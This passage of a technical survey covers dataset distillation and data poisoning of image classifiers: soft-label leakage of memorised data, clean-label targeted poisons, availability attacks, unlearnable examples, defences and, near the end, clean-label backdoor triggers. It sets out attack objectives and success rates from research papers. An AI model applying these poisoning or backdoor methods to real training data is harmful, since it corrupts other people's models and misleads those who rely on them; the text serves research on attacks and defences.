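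### Soft labels that reveal memorised facts

One explanation for these results is that soft labels describe real similarities, for instance between dogs and bears, which help a student classify new pictures. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed that possibility by using random inputs with randomly assigned classes, so the data had no pattern. A teacher can fit such data only by memorising it, and nobody can predict the class of a new input better than by guessing.

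In one experiment, a teacher memorised a whole dataset, and a student trained on some of the inputs with the teacher's soft labels and was tested on the rest. In a small example with two-dimensional inputs and 20 classes, a student trained on 60% of the data classified about 66% of the held-out inputs correctly, compared with about 6% for a student trained on hard labels. The student trained on soft labels had recovered arbitrary facts that were not among its training examples.

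A linear teacher with two classes shows how this is possible. The teacher gives an input x the score w · x, where w is a list of d weights, and the sign of the score is its answer. If the student is given the score itself, every example is an equation with the d weights as unknowns, and d independent equations determine all of them. Suppose the teacher has memorised n examples and the student sees a fraction ρ of them. The student can then work out the teacher exactly if ρn ≥ d, or

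n/d ≥ 1/ρ

For large d, a linear teacher can memorise random labels only if n/d is below about 2. Perfect recovery therefore needs n/d to lie between 1/ρ and 2, which is possible only if the student is trained on more than half of the examples.

With 1,600 weights, for instance, a teacher can memorise 2,400 random examples. A student that gets the teacher's scores for 80% of them has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so it can solve for the weights and then label the other 480 examples correctly. In experiments with the same number of weights and the same fraction, held-out accuracy passed 99% when the ratio of memorised examples to weights was about 1.26, close to the predicted 1.25. With somewhat fewer examples, the student recovered only part of the teacher's function but still did better than chance.

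Soft labels contain probabilities instead of scores, so their content depends on the temperature. At a temperature near zero they become hard labels, and at a very high one every class gets the same probability, so both extremes destroy the information about the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová tested temperatures between these extremes on small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training some teachers after they had memorised their 3,830 training sums but before they could add. At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers recovered memorised sums that the students had not seen, and recovered all of them if they saw enough of the others, but did no better than their teachers on new sums. At a temperature of 0.1, the choice of teacher no longer mattered, and students with enough examples learned to add.

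Networks with a hidden layer can fit the soft labels in two ways. A student may memorise the labels one by one, which gives it some accuracy on the held-out examples. With enough data, it can also match the teacher's whole function, and in some runs training and held-out accuracy suddenly jumped to 100% together. In a case where students normally recovered everything, they did much worse when even the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each soft label was set to zero. Qin and colleagues had found that on natural images the largest probabilities carry most of the useful information. Keeping only the largest probabilities is a common way to save space, but it may therefore preserve what a teacher has learned about similar classes and lose much of what it has memorised.

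Behrens and Zdeborová also tested GPT-2, a language model, with an added classifier. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the rest, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing. No student fully matched the teacher. The data were artificial, and the students received the teacher's probability for every class, which is much more information than a language model gets from ordinary text written by another model.

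### Pixels, labels and the network that learns from them

Whether the information is in the images or the labels depends on the kind of label. With hard labels, any advantage that distilled images have over random photographs under the same training must come from the pixels. *DD-Ranking* reports an advantage of 30.9 percentage points for trajectory matching on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. When a teacher supplies many soft labels for each image, most of the information is in the labels, and ordinary photographs work as well as distilled images.

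Information in pixels depends more on which network learns from it than information in soft labels does. With 100 random photographs per ImageNet class, Qin and colleagues' ResNet-18 students reached 53.4% accuracy with soft labels from another ResNet-18 and 53.5% with labels from a ResNet-50. Wallace's digit labels on pictures of clothing also worked for a network with different starting weights. Optimised pixels can lose much of their usefulness for training when the network's design changes, and some of Wang and colleagues' images did so when only the starting weights changed.

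How much accuracy distilled images lose when used with a different network seems to depend on how similarly the two networks represent images. Cazenavette and colleagues measured this similarity for large pre-trained models by counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours two models share in their feature spaces. Images made with DINO-v2 transferred best to EVA-02, the model it shared the most neighbours with, while CLIP and MoCo-v3 shared the fewest and transferred worst. Accuracy also depends on how the images are optimised. Without random crops, flips and noise during optimisation, average accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet fell from 87.2% to 68.6% on the model used to make the images, and from 77.8% to 33.3% on the others.

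Distilling the same dataset with different models can also produce quite different images. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled a dataset of four dog breeds, each always shown against its own background, such as bulldogs in forests. The images made with DINO-v2 showed recognisable dogs, while those made with MoCo-v3 showed little besides the backgrounds. On test photographs with the backgrounds switched, a classifier trained on the full dataset got 78% right using DINO-v2's features and 36% using MoCo-v3's.

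## Correctly labelled images that make a classifier get one chosen image wrong

Clean-label poisoning uses images with altered pixels, as a relabelled dataset does, but every label still looks right to a person, so a picture labelled "frog" shows a frog. Targeted attacks of this kind try to make a network trained on such pictures misclassify one particular test image, for example by labelling a certain aeroplane a frog. The attacker does not alter the test image, and the network's accuracy on other images hardly changes.

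Shafahi and colleagues call the aeroplane the target and the original frog picture the base image. The attacker alters the base image slightly to make a poison image, which goes into the training set with the label "frog".

### Feature collision

The method of Shafahi and colleagues, called feature collision, searches for an image that a person would take for the base image but that the network represents almost exactly as it represents the target. If b is the base image, t is the target, and f(x) stands for the activations of the last hidden layer on an image x, the poison is the x that minimises

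‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the poison's distance from the target in feature space, and the second is its distance from the base image in pixels. A larger β makes the poison look more like the base. The search starts with a copy of the base image and alternates between a gradient step that brings the copy's features closer to the target's and a step that moves its pixels part of the way back toward the base.

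Ilyas and colleagues later used the same feature-space distance to build their matched images, but let the pixels change by any amount. Here the second term keeps the change small, so a finished poison is an adversarial example that a network trained on clean data would assign to the target's class.

When the network retrains, the decision boundary has to move until the poison, which is labelled "frog", is on the frog side. The target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too. Training doesn't correct this error because the target is not in the training set.

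A classifier with two features shows the shift. Fish have features (1, 0) and dogs have (−1, 0). The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "fish" if the score is positive. The smallest weights that give every fish a score of at least 1 and every dog a score of at most −1 are (1, 0). The target is an unusual fish with features (1, 2). It scores 1, so the classifier labels it correctly.

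The attacker now adds a poison dog with the features (0.8, 1.8), close to the target. It also needs a score of at most −1, and the smallest weights that meet this requirement and still satisfy those for the other images are (1, −1). These weights turn the boundary by 45 degrees. Ordinary fish and dogs still score 1 and −1, because their second feature is zero. The target now scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier labels it a dog.

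The attacker in this scheme knows the network and its weights, which is plausible if the victim starts from a publicly available network. The attacker also needs to have the target image in advance and a way to get at least one altered image into the training set. The attacker does not need to know the other training images or control the labels, because an honest person would give the altered image the label the attacker wants.

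### Frozen features and full training

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They froze all its layers except the last, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test photograph as the target and one poisoned image in the training set. The attack succeeded every time, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had earlier succeeded 57% of the time on the same task with another method.

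The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could always fit the poison along with everything else. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. To check the mechanism, they measured the angle between the decision boundaries with and without the poison, which averaged 23 degrees.

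They then trained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, starting from weights already trained on clean images. A single poisoned image failed to cause the error. Before retraining, a poisoned frog was next to the target aeroplane in feature space. Afterwards, the frog was back among the frogs, the aeroplane was still among the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary had barely moved.

A network with frozen early layers can fit the poison only by moving its final boundary. When every layer can change, training on the poison tends to remove the weakness the attack depends on, because it can correct the flaw in the early layers that made a frog look like an aeroplane. Adversarial training works in the same way.

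To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from 50 different base images and blended the target into each one at an opacity of up to 30%. The network could then no longer easily separate the poisons from the target. Retraining moved the target, along with the poisons, into the base class's part of feature space, while the boundary again barely moved. With 50 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. It succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and for 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence.

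Blending a copy of the target into the poison images weakens the claim that they are clean. Shafahi and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't know the target would seldom notice the copy, but acknowledge that some of the frog images made for aeroplane targets do not look clean. In a case they examined in detail, the attack failed if they left out either the blending or the optimisation in feature space, or if they made all the poisons from one base image.

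### Surrounding the target

Feature collision requires the attacker to know the network's feature space. Two networks can represent the same pictures differently, so a poison that sits next to the target in one may be far from it in another. An attacker could try to make the poison collide with the target in many networks at once, but this constrains the pixels so much that parts of the target become visible in the poison. In one example from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a poisoned picture of a hook contained almost a whole fish.

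Zhu and colleagues set a looser goal, in which several poisons together surround the target. They prove that two statements about feature space are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in a class also puts the target in that class.
2. The target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

The set of all such averages is a convex polytope with the poisons at its corners, which gives the attack its name. In the fish and dog example, two poison dogs at (1, 1) and (1, 3) are each further from the target than the single poison was, but the target at (1, 2) is halfway between them. Any linear classifier therefore gives the target the average of the two poisons' scores, so if both scores are negative, the target's is too. A single poison doesn't guarantee this, because a boundary can pass between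 the poison and a target close to it.

The attack uses a group of substitute networks that the attacker has trained. If fᵢ(x) stands for the features of image x in the i-th network, and pⱼ is the j-th poison, the attack minimises

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

over both the poisons and the averaging weights cᵢⱼ, while each pixel value stays within a fixed distance of the original. Every network has its own averaging weights, so the target can be anywhere inside the polytope, and in a different place for each network. This leaves room for error when the poisons meet an unfamiliar network. Zhu and colleagues also switched off random units of the substitute networks during the search, a technique known as dropout, which in effect gave them many more networks to optimise against.

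They tested the attack on 50 different frog images, each time using five poisoned ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%). The victim models had eight designs, two of which were not used in the substitute models, and each victim started from its own random weights. With frozen features, feature collision succeeded no more than half the time on any design, while the polytope attack's success rate reached or came close to 50% on most of them. Some attacks worked even when the substitutes and the victim had trained on entirely different images.

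When the victim retrained all its layers, the success rate fell almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues raised it again by surrounding the target with poison images in the feature spaces of several layers at once. The attack then succeeded more than 60% of the time against architectures that were among the substitutes, but it still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs more from those of the substitutes.

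### Optimising poisons through simulated training

Both methods arrange the features of a trained network and rely on retraining to do the rest. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, optimised the outcome of training itself. If X is the set of poisons, C the clean training images and y′ the false class, their problem is to find the X that minimises

L(t, y′; θ*(X))

where θ*(X) are the weights that result from training on C and X together. This is a bilevel problem of the same form as dataset distillation, with a different goal:

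| | Dataset distillation | MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the method optimises | A few synthetic ones | A few real ones, which may change only slightly |
| Images that the network trains on | Only the synthetic ones | The poisons and the clean training images |
| Loss to be lowered after training | Real images with their true labels | The target with a false label |

MetaPoison has a harder task than Wang and colleagues' distilled-image attack, which needed only one gradient step. MetaPoison's images must look like ordinary photographs, and their effect must last through a full training run in which usually at least 99% of the images are clean.

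Nobody can compute the exact effect of a pixel on a full training run of a deep network, so Huang and colleagues simulate only two steps:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(C and X; θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(C and X; θ₁)

They measured the loss of the false label on the target at θ₂, backpropagated it to the poisons' pixels and adjusted the pixels to lower the loss. As with distilled images, poisons made with a single network overfitted to its current weights and failed to steer newly initialised networks. To prevent this, they averaged the loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. They trained each network a little further between adjustments and restarted it from new random weights when its training finished. The finished poisons should push a network towards the false label at any stage of training.

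Huang and colleagues repeated Shafahi and colleagues' fine-tuning test with their own method, which succeeded every time with about 25 poisons in 50,000 images, without blending the target into the poisons. They then attacked networks trained from random weights, which no earlier clean-label attack had fooled. For each pair of classes, they chose ten targets and trained six networks on each poisoned set. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the classes and the network design, while feature collision never succeeded.

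The poisons' features were also different. In a successful fine-tuning attack with five poisons, the poisons were neither next to the target in feature space nor among the images of the target's class, but retraining still moved the target across the boundary. Huang and colleagues had specified only the result, and they doubt that people could easily interpret the mechanism the optimisation found.

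Feature collision can only give the target the class of the poisons, but an attack defined by its result can be designed to produce other results. Huang and colleagues altered bird pictures making up 10% of the training set so that networks trained on it would no longer recognise a chosen bird. The networks misclassified that bird every time. In another experiment, they spread the poisons over all ten classes and chose the target's false class separately. The target received that class 40% to 50% of the time.

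### Matching the target's gradient

MetaPoison is too slow for large datasets. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimate that using it to poison ImageNet would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their method takes less than four hours. It makes correctly labelled images that push the weights in the same direction as training on the target with the false label, which would teach the classifier that label directly. Attackers cannot add the mislabelled target itself because the label would look wrong.

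The method takes a network already trained on clean data, holds its weights fixed and minimises

1 − cos(∇L(t, y′), Σ ∇L(pᵢ, yᵢ))

where the first gradient comes from the target with its false label and the second from all the poisons with their correct labels. The value is 0 when the two gradients point the same way. Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same measure for dataset distillation, but here the poisons have to reproduce the gradient of one mislabelled image that is absent from the dataset.

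Geiping and colleagues prove that every training step makes the false label more likely if the steps are small enough and the gradient of the whole training loss stays less than 90 degrees from the gradient of the target's loss under the false label. They optimise the poisons at only one set of weights, which doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay aligned for the rest of training, so they measured the alignment on a ResNet-18. The two gradients stayed aligned on average throughout training on the poisoned data, but on clean data they were aligned only at first, and later training made the false label less likely.

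On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time and the feature-collision objective 1.25%. The attack is sensitive to routine details of training, such as random crops and flips. Poisons made without crops and flips worked every time on networks trained without them, but 32.5% of the time on networks trained with them. When Geiping and colleagues also applied random crops and flips while making the poisons, the success rate on networks trained with them rose to 91.25%.

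On ImageNet, the attack altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255 and succeeded against a newly trained ResNet-18 80% of the time. That is eight successes in ten trials, each with a different target and a separately trained network. The 0.05% figure understates the scale of the attack, because the altered images, about 600 in total, all come from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to and make up roughly half of it.

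Both groups also tested their attacks on a commercial service, Google's Cloud AutoML, which hides its network design and training procedure. MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Gradient matching on ImageNet, with larger changes of 32/255, made the false label the top prediction in one of five runs and put it in the top five predictions in all of them. So these attacks can work without knowledge of the victim's network, although they succeed much less often.

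### How much the success rates depend on the test

These percentages come from different networks, datasets, limits and numbers of poisons, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original tests with randomly chosen classes and targets, changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials of each version.

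| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (as in the original) |
| Changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

In the feature-collision test, the victim retrains the whole network with 50 poisons. The attack's success rate starts at 92%, well above the 53% to 60% that Shafahi and colleagues reported, so even a close recreation produced a different result. The rate falls below 20% under every other condition in the table. The polytope attack is more robust, but it also usually fails when the victim's design is unknown.

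The result for the flipped target matters in practice because the attacks aim to make a network misclassify one exact photograph. An attacker who wanted a security camera to overlook a particular car would not know in advance which picture of it the camera would take. Flipping an image changes its pixels a lot, and Schwarzschild and colleagues use the flipped image only as a rough stand-in for a new photograph.

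They also question whether the poisons are always clean. Feature collision limits the pixel change with a penalty instead of a fixed bound, and in one of their examples it made a cat unrecognisable. The original polytope attack allowed changes of about 25/255, three times the usual limit, and could produce very noisy images. A person checking each image might reject them.

The percentage of poisoned images isn't a good measure of an attacker's effort either. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of the polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, so which attack looks stronger depends on the size of the dataset. To estimate how many images one attacker might realistically supply, they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that no single source provided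 more than 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who supplied a tenth of one class would control 0.01% of the images, a fifth of the share that Geiping and colleagues used on ImageNet.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a common benchmark, with 1% of the images poisoned and changes of at most 8/255. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Bullseye Polytope is a later variant of the polytope attack.

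| Attack | Frozen features, known network | Frozen features, unknown network | Training from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Gradient matching was the only one of these attacks that seriously threatened CIFAR-10 networks trained from random weights. Its 26% success rate is an average over three network designs. The rate was 45% for ResNet-18, the design used to make the poisons, and 8% for VGG11. Geiping and colleagues raised the average to about 41%, and the VGG11 rate to 35%, by making the poisons with two networks of each design. But on TinyImageNet, also with training from random weights, Bullseye Polytope did better, succeeding in 44% of trials compared with 32% for gradient matching.

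Even a fair average hides large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, trying each of the nine false classes on eight newly initialised networks. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked on all eight networks for 59% of the 900 combinations of image and false class, and on three or fewer for 17%.

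Xu and colleagues could partly predict which target images would resist attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all networks and stages of training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes most often classified correctly, and 94% of the time on those least often classified correctly. Some images in the second group may have been misclassified even without an attack. Across all ten classes, a clean network already gave the false class in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and false class, and Xu and colleagues excluded these cases when they compared false classes.

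A finished network's confidence can miss vulnerable images that this record identifies. In a test with birds as the false class, one group of aeroplane images had slightly less consistent records but final confidence of almost 100%, and attacks on them succeeded about 90% of the time. But on TinyImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class, the images with the poorest records were sometimes the hardest to poison.

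Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an attack by its success on the hardest targets. That measure suits cases where the attacker needs one specific image misclassified. An attacker who would accept any of several images can pick an easy one, so the average success rate understates the danger.

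## Correctly labelled images that spoil a whole classifier or plant a trigger

Targeted attacks change a network's answer for one chosen image. An attacker who can alter the whole training set can instead ruin the network's accuracy on almost every image, again with changes too small to notice and without changing the labels. Nakkiran pointed this out in a 2019 addendum to his comment on Ilyas and colleagues. The attack follows from the relabelled dataset, so he needed no new experiment.

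### Renaming the classes

A network trained on the fixed-shift relabelled dataset, where each altered picture has the label of the next class ("deer" for a cat), gave 43.7% of ordinary test images their true class. Nakkiran's argument turns this into an attack in four steps:

1. Training makes no use of what the class names mean. If we rename the classes throughout the training set, we get the same network with its answers renamed in the same way.
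2. Move every label in the relabelled set back one place. The altered cats go from "deer" to "cat", and every other picture also gets its true label back. The pixels stay as they were.
3. The network's answers also move back one place. It now calls a real deer a cat and a real cat a bird.
4. The first network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images, so the new one gives the class before the true one for the same 43.7%.

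The first network also gave 16.2% of test images the class after the true one. Renaming makes those answers correct, so the new network's accuracy would be 16.2%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images. Nakkiran expected that an attacker could force any other reassignment of the classes, such as swapping cats and dogs.

Perturbations that exploit only one network's quirks do much less damage as poisons than ordinary ones. With the same renaming, a network trained on Nakkiran's non-transferring L-infinity perturbations would be 75.9% accurate, compared with 40.4% for one trained on ordinary perturbations.

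### Adversarial examples with their correct labels

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues carried out this kind of attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, then used 250 steps of projected gradient descent to alter every training image by at most 8/255, keeping the correct labels. One version pushes each image away from its true class in whatever direction works best. The other pushes all images of a class towards the same wrong class. The table shows how accurately new ResNet-18 networks, trained from random weights, classified ordinary images.

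| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Pushed away from the true class | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Pushed towards a fixed wrong class | 7.25% | 1.45% |

The large difference on ImageNet probably arises because the attack without a fixed wrong class pushes many images into a few of the 1,000 classes. The added patterns are then weak predictors of the labels, so a network can ignore them.

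On CIFAR-10, both versions reduce accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, so the networks had learned something that led to wrong predictions. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisons fitted 99.99% of them but correctly classified only 6.16% of the original, unaltered images.

Fowl and colleagues explain this with non-robust features. If the attack pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat", the altered picture contains cat features under the label "dog", and a network trained on it learns to call real cats dogs. The network's mistakes on ordinary photographs closely followed this pattern. When they relabelled each poison with the class that the attacked network assigned to it, a new ResNet-18 trained on the poisons reached 78.98% accuracy. Poisons made with an adversarially trained network, which uses different features, left accuracy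 at 81.79%.

To check whether the labels alone could explain the 78.98%, they had the same network label photographs of house numbers with CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a ResNet-18 on these images. It classified 30.19% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. That is far below 78.98% but about three times the accuracy of random guessing, so part of the recovery may be the kind of distillation that Wallace described.

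### Images meant to be useless for training

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, had a protective purpose. They wanted people to be able to post photographs that look normal but are useless to anyone who collects them to train a model. Their method does the opposite of an adversarial attack, since it changes each image to make its correct label easier to predict. It looks for the perturbations δ in

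min over θ, min over δ of E[L(x + δ, y; θ)]

where θ are a network's weights and each change stays within 8/255. The algorithm trains the network for a few steps, adjusts the perturbations to lower the loss further, and repeats both until the network makes almost no errors on the altered images. An image with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so a network trained on it should learn little from its visible content.

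A separate perturbation for each image lowered a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and one shared perturbation per class lowered it from 94.95% to 16.42%. The perturbations also lowered the accuracy of networks with other designs.

The damage nearly disappears if some of the training data is clean. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered 80% of the images, a network trained on the whole mixture reached 86.85% accuracy. A network trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.30%, so the 40,000 altered images added only about 2.5 percentage points. The method therefore fails as sabotage, but it still offers some protection, because whoever collected the altered images gained little from them.

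Huang, Ma and colleagues tested the protection on photographs of faces, altering the training pictures of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. The trained network named these 50 people correctly in 16% of new, unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The protection was weaker against a method many systems use, which only compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The network had learned good facial features from the rest of the collection, so it still made this comparison well for the 50 people, though less well than for others.

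Huang, Ma and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations made separately for each image to raise the loss cannot stop a network from learning, whereas Fowl and colleagues got their lowest accuracies with that kind. The strength of the attack may explain some of this disagreement. Huang, Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of projected gradient descent. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 76.35% with a one-step attack, 16.53% with 50 steps and 6.25% with 250.

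### Shortcuts and features of the wrong class

Perturbations that raise the loss and perturbations that lower it both ruin a classifier, which suggests that they have something in common. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. The classifier fitted between 91.5% and 100% of them for every attack tested, compared with 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On this account, the perturbation is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label so easily that the network learns little about what a frog looks like. Ordinary test images don't contain the shortcut, so the network fails on them.

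If that is enough to explain the damage, perturbations with no connection to any image or trained network should work too. Yu and colleagues made some by choosing a random corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class and scattering points around it. They turned each point into a pattern of coloured squares, scaled it down and added it to an image of that class. A ResNet-18 trained on the results got 13.54% of CIFAR-10 test images right. Making the patterns took under three seconds, while the optimised perturbations for 100 ImageNet classes took more than seven hours. The squares mattered because patterns that varied from pixel to pixel did little harm once training included random crops and flips.

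So an easy shortcut is enough to ruin a classifier. Yu and colleagues also suggested that all these attacks depend on perturbations that a linear classifier can separate. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues found an exception in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023): autoregressive perturbations, in which a fixed rule computes each value from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, a smaller share than it fitted of ordinary images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached only 13.77% accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate the perturbations, so they may still be a nonlinear shortcut.

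Shortcuts do not fully explain Fowl and colleagues' poisons. A meaningless shortcut would not explain why a network calls real cats dogs, or why corrected labels restore 78.98% accuracy. To test further whether networks learn real features or only a shortcut, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained networks on poisoned images, froze all layers except the last, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. Retraining should repair a network that has learned real features but attached them to the wrong classes, and should help little if the network has learned only a shortcut.

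| Training images | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Poisons of Fowl and colleagues | 69.99% |
| Unlearnable examples, one perturbation per image | 39.56% |
| Unlearnable examples, one perturbation per class | 34.09% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79% |

The results mostly fit. Features learned from Fowl and colleagues' poisons kept improving throughout training, although the network's own accuracy stayed below chance. The unlearnable examples yielded almost no useful features. The random noise is a pure shortcut, but a network trained on it still learned useful features in the first few passes through the data, then lost them as training went on. A high figure in the table therefore doesn't prove that the perturbations themselves contained real features, though it does show that someone who collects "protected" images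 may still be able to train good features on them.

### How much accuracy a defender can recover

Adversarial training undoes much of this damage. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that if an attacker moved every image by at most ε, a network's average loss on the original data cannot exceed its adversarial loss on the poisoned data. The bound holds because each original image lies within ε of its poisoned version, and adversarial training penalises errors anywhere within that distance of the training images.

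Their theoretical example, which resembles the data of Tsipras and colleagues, shows what changes inside the classifier. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature averages y, and d weak features average 0.01y, all with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier weights each feature by its average. With d = 40,000, it is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each value by 0.02 can move the average of every weak feature to −0.01y. The best weights for the poisoned data are then

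(1, −0.01, ..., −0.01)

On clean data, the strong feature contributes y to the average score and the weak ones contribute −0.01 × 0.01y × 40,000 = −4y, which totals −3y. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + 40,000 × 0.01²) = √5, so the classifier is right only 9% of the time. Adversarial training with the same limit of 0.02 makes it stop using the weak features, and the strong one alone gives 84.1%. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, except the part that depended on the weak features.

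The attacker could instead strengthen the weak features, moving their averages to 0.03y. The classifier would then rely on them too much, but would still be right 98.4% of the time. Tao and colleagues proved that strengthening these features always does less harm than reversing them, and their experiments showed the same pattern. Perturbations generated with a trained network reduced a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 15.70% when they favoured a wrong class and to 61.35% when they favoured the true class. Adversarial training raised these figures to 84.18% and 86.74%, compared with 85.18% for adversarial training on clean images.

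Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested eleven kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave between 84% and 87% accuracy on nine of them. The other two, at about 12%, used one-pixel shortcuts, which change a single pixel by any amount. Such a change exceeds the limit used in adversarial training, so the proof does not cover it. A much cheaper method worked on the plain one-pixel version. They trained a linear classifier on the poisoned images, then removed from every image the directions that the classifier used. If W is the matrix of its weights and Q a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions, the cleaned images are

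X′ = (I − QQᵀ)X

This raised accuracy from 15.35% to 87.94%. It worked well on every dataset with a single pattern per class, because the classifier's weights came to resemble the pattern. On Fowl and colleagues' poisons, accuracy was still only 14.74%.

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) reports that simple compression restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average across twelve poisoning methods. Blurring the images had restored accuracy to only 11.94% in Fowl and colleagues' tests, so a defence that changes the pixels has to suit the perturbation. Liu and colleagues report that the best form of compression depends on the type of network used to make the poisons.

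Attackers have responded with poisons designed to survive these defences. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports poisons that make adversarial training ineffective, even when the victim's training algorithm differs from the one used to make the poisons. Robust unlearnable examples had the same aim, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% accuracy by training on those images with different adversarial training settings. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) found that poisons gradually lose their effect as adversarial training allows larger changes to the images. Poisons adapted to compression did not reliably defeat it in Liu and colleagues' tests.

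None of these defences fully restores ordinary accuracy, and adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. According to Fowl and colleagues, it reduces a ResNet-50's accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%. An attacker who only wants to make a dataset less attractive could count that as a success. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that people who want to protect their photographs have a harder task, because they cannot change a picture once others have copied it. The perturbation has to withstand every method invented later. Researchers have nevertheless extended the idea to text, music, graphs and medical images, according to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025).

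### Training a response to a trigger

A backdoor makes a classifier give a target class chosen by the attacker when a test image contains a trigger, such as a small pattern or an object. The classifier behaves normally on other images. In one early example, a traffic-sign classifier classified most signs correctly but labelled a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit. Attackers usually create a backdoor by adding training images that contain the trigger and are labelled with the target class. An inspector can catch these images because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong.

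*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) describes a clean-label backdoor attack that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry introduced in 2019. The attacker takes pictures that belong to the target class, makes their natural features harder for the network to use, either with adversarial perturbations or by blending images with a generative model, and then adds the trigger. Since the natural features no longer predict the label well, the network learns to rely on the trigger. Every label is correct, but an inspector might notice the trigger in the training pictures.

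Later attacks leave the trigger out of the training set. They alter pictures of the target class so that training on them has the same effect as training on mislabelled pictures with the trigger, and the network still learns to respond to it.

### Backdoors as dataset distillation

Dao, Doan and Wong wrote down this last kind of attack as a dataset distillation problem. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a cat as a koala whenever there is a tennis ball in the picture. Photographs of cats with tennis balls, labelled "koala", would teach this directly. The attacker instead looks for small changes δ to a few real photographs of koalas such that

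argmin over θ of L(altered koalas; θ) ≈ argmin over θ of L(mislabelled cats; θ)

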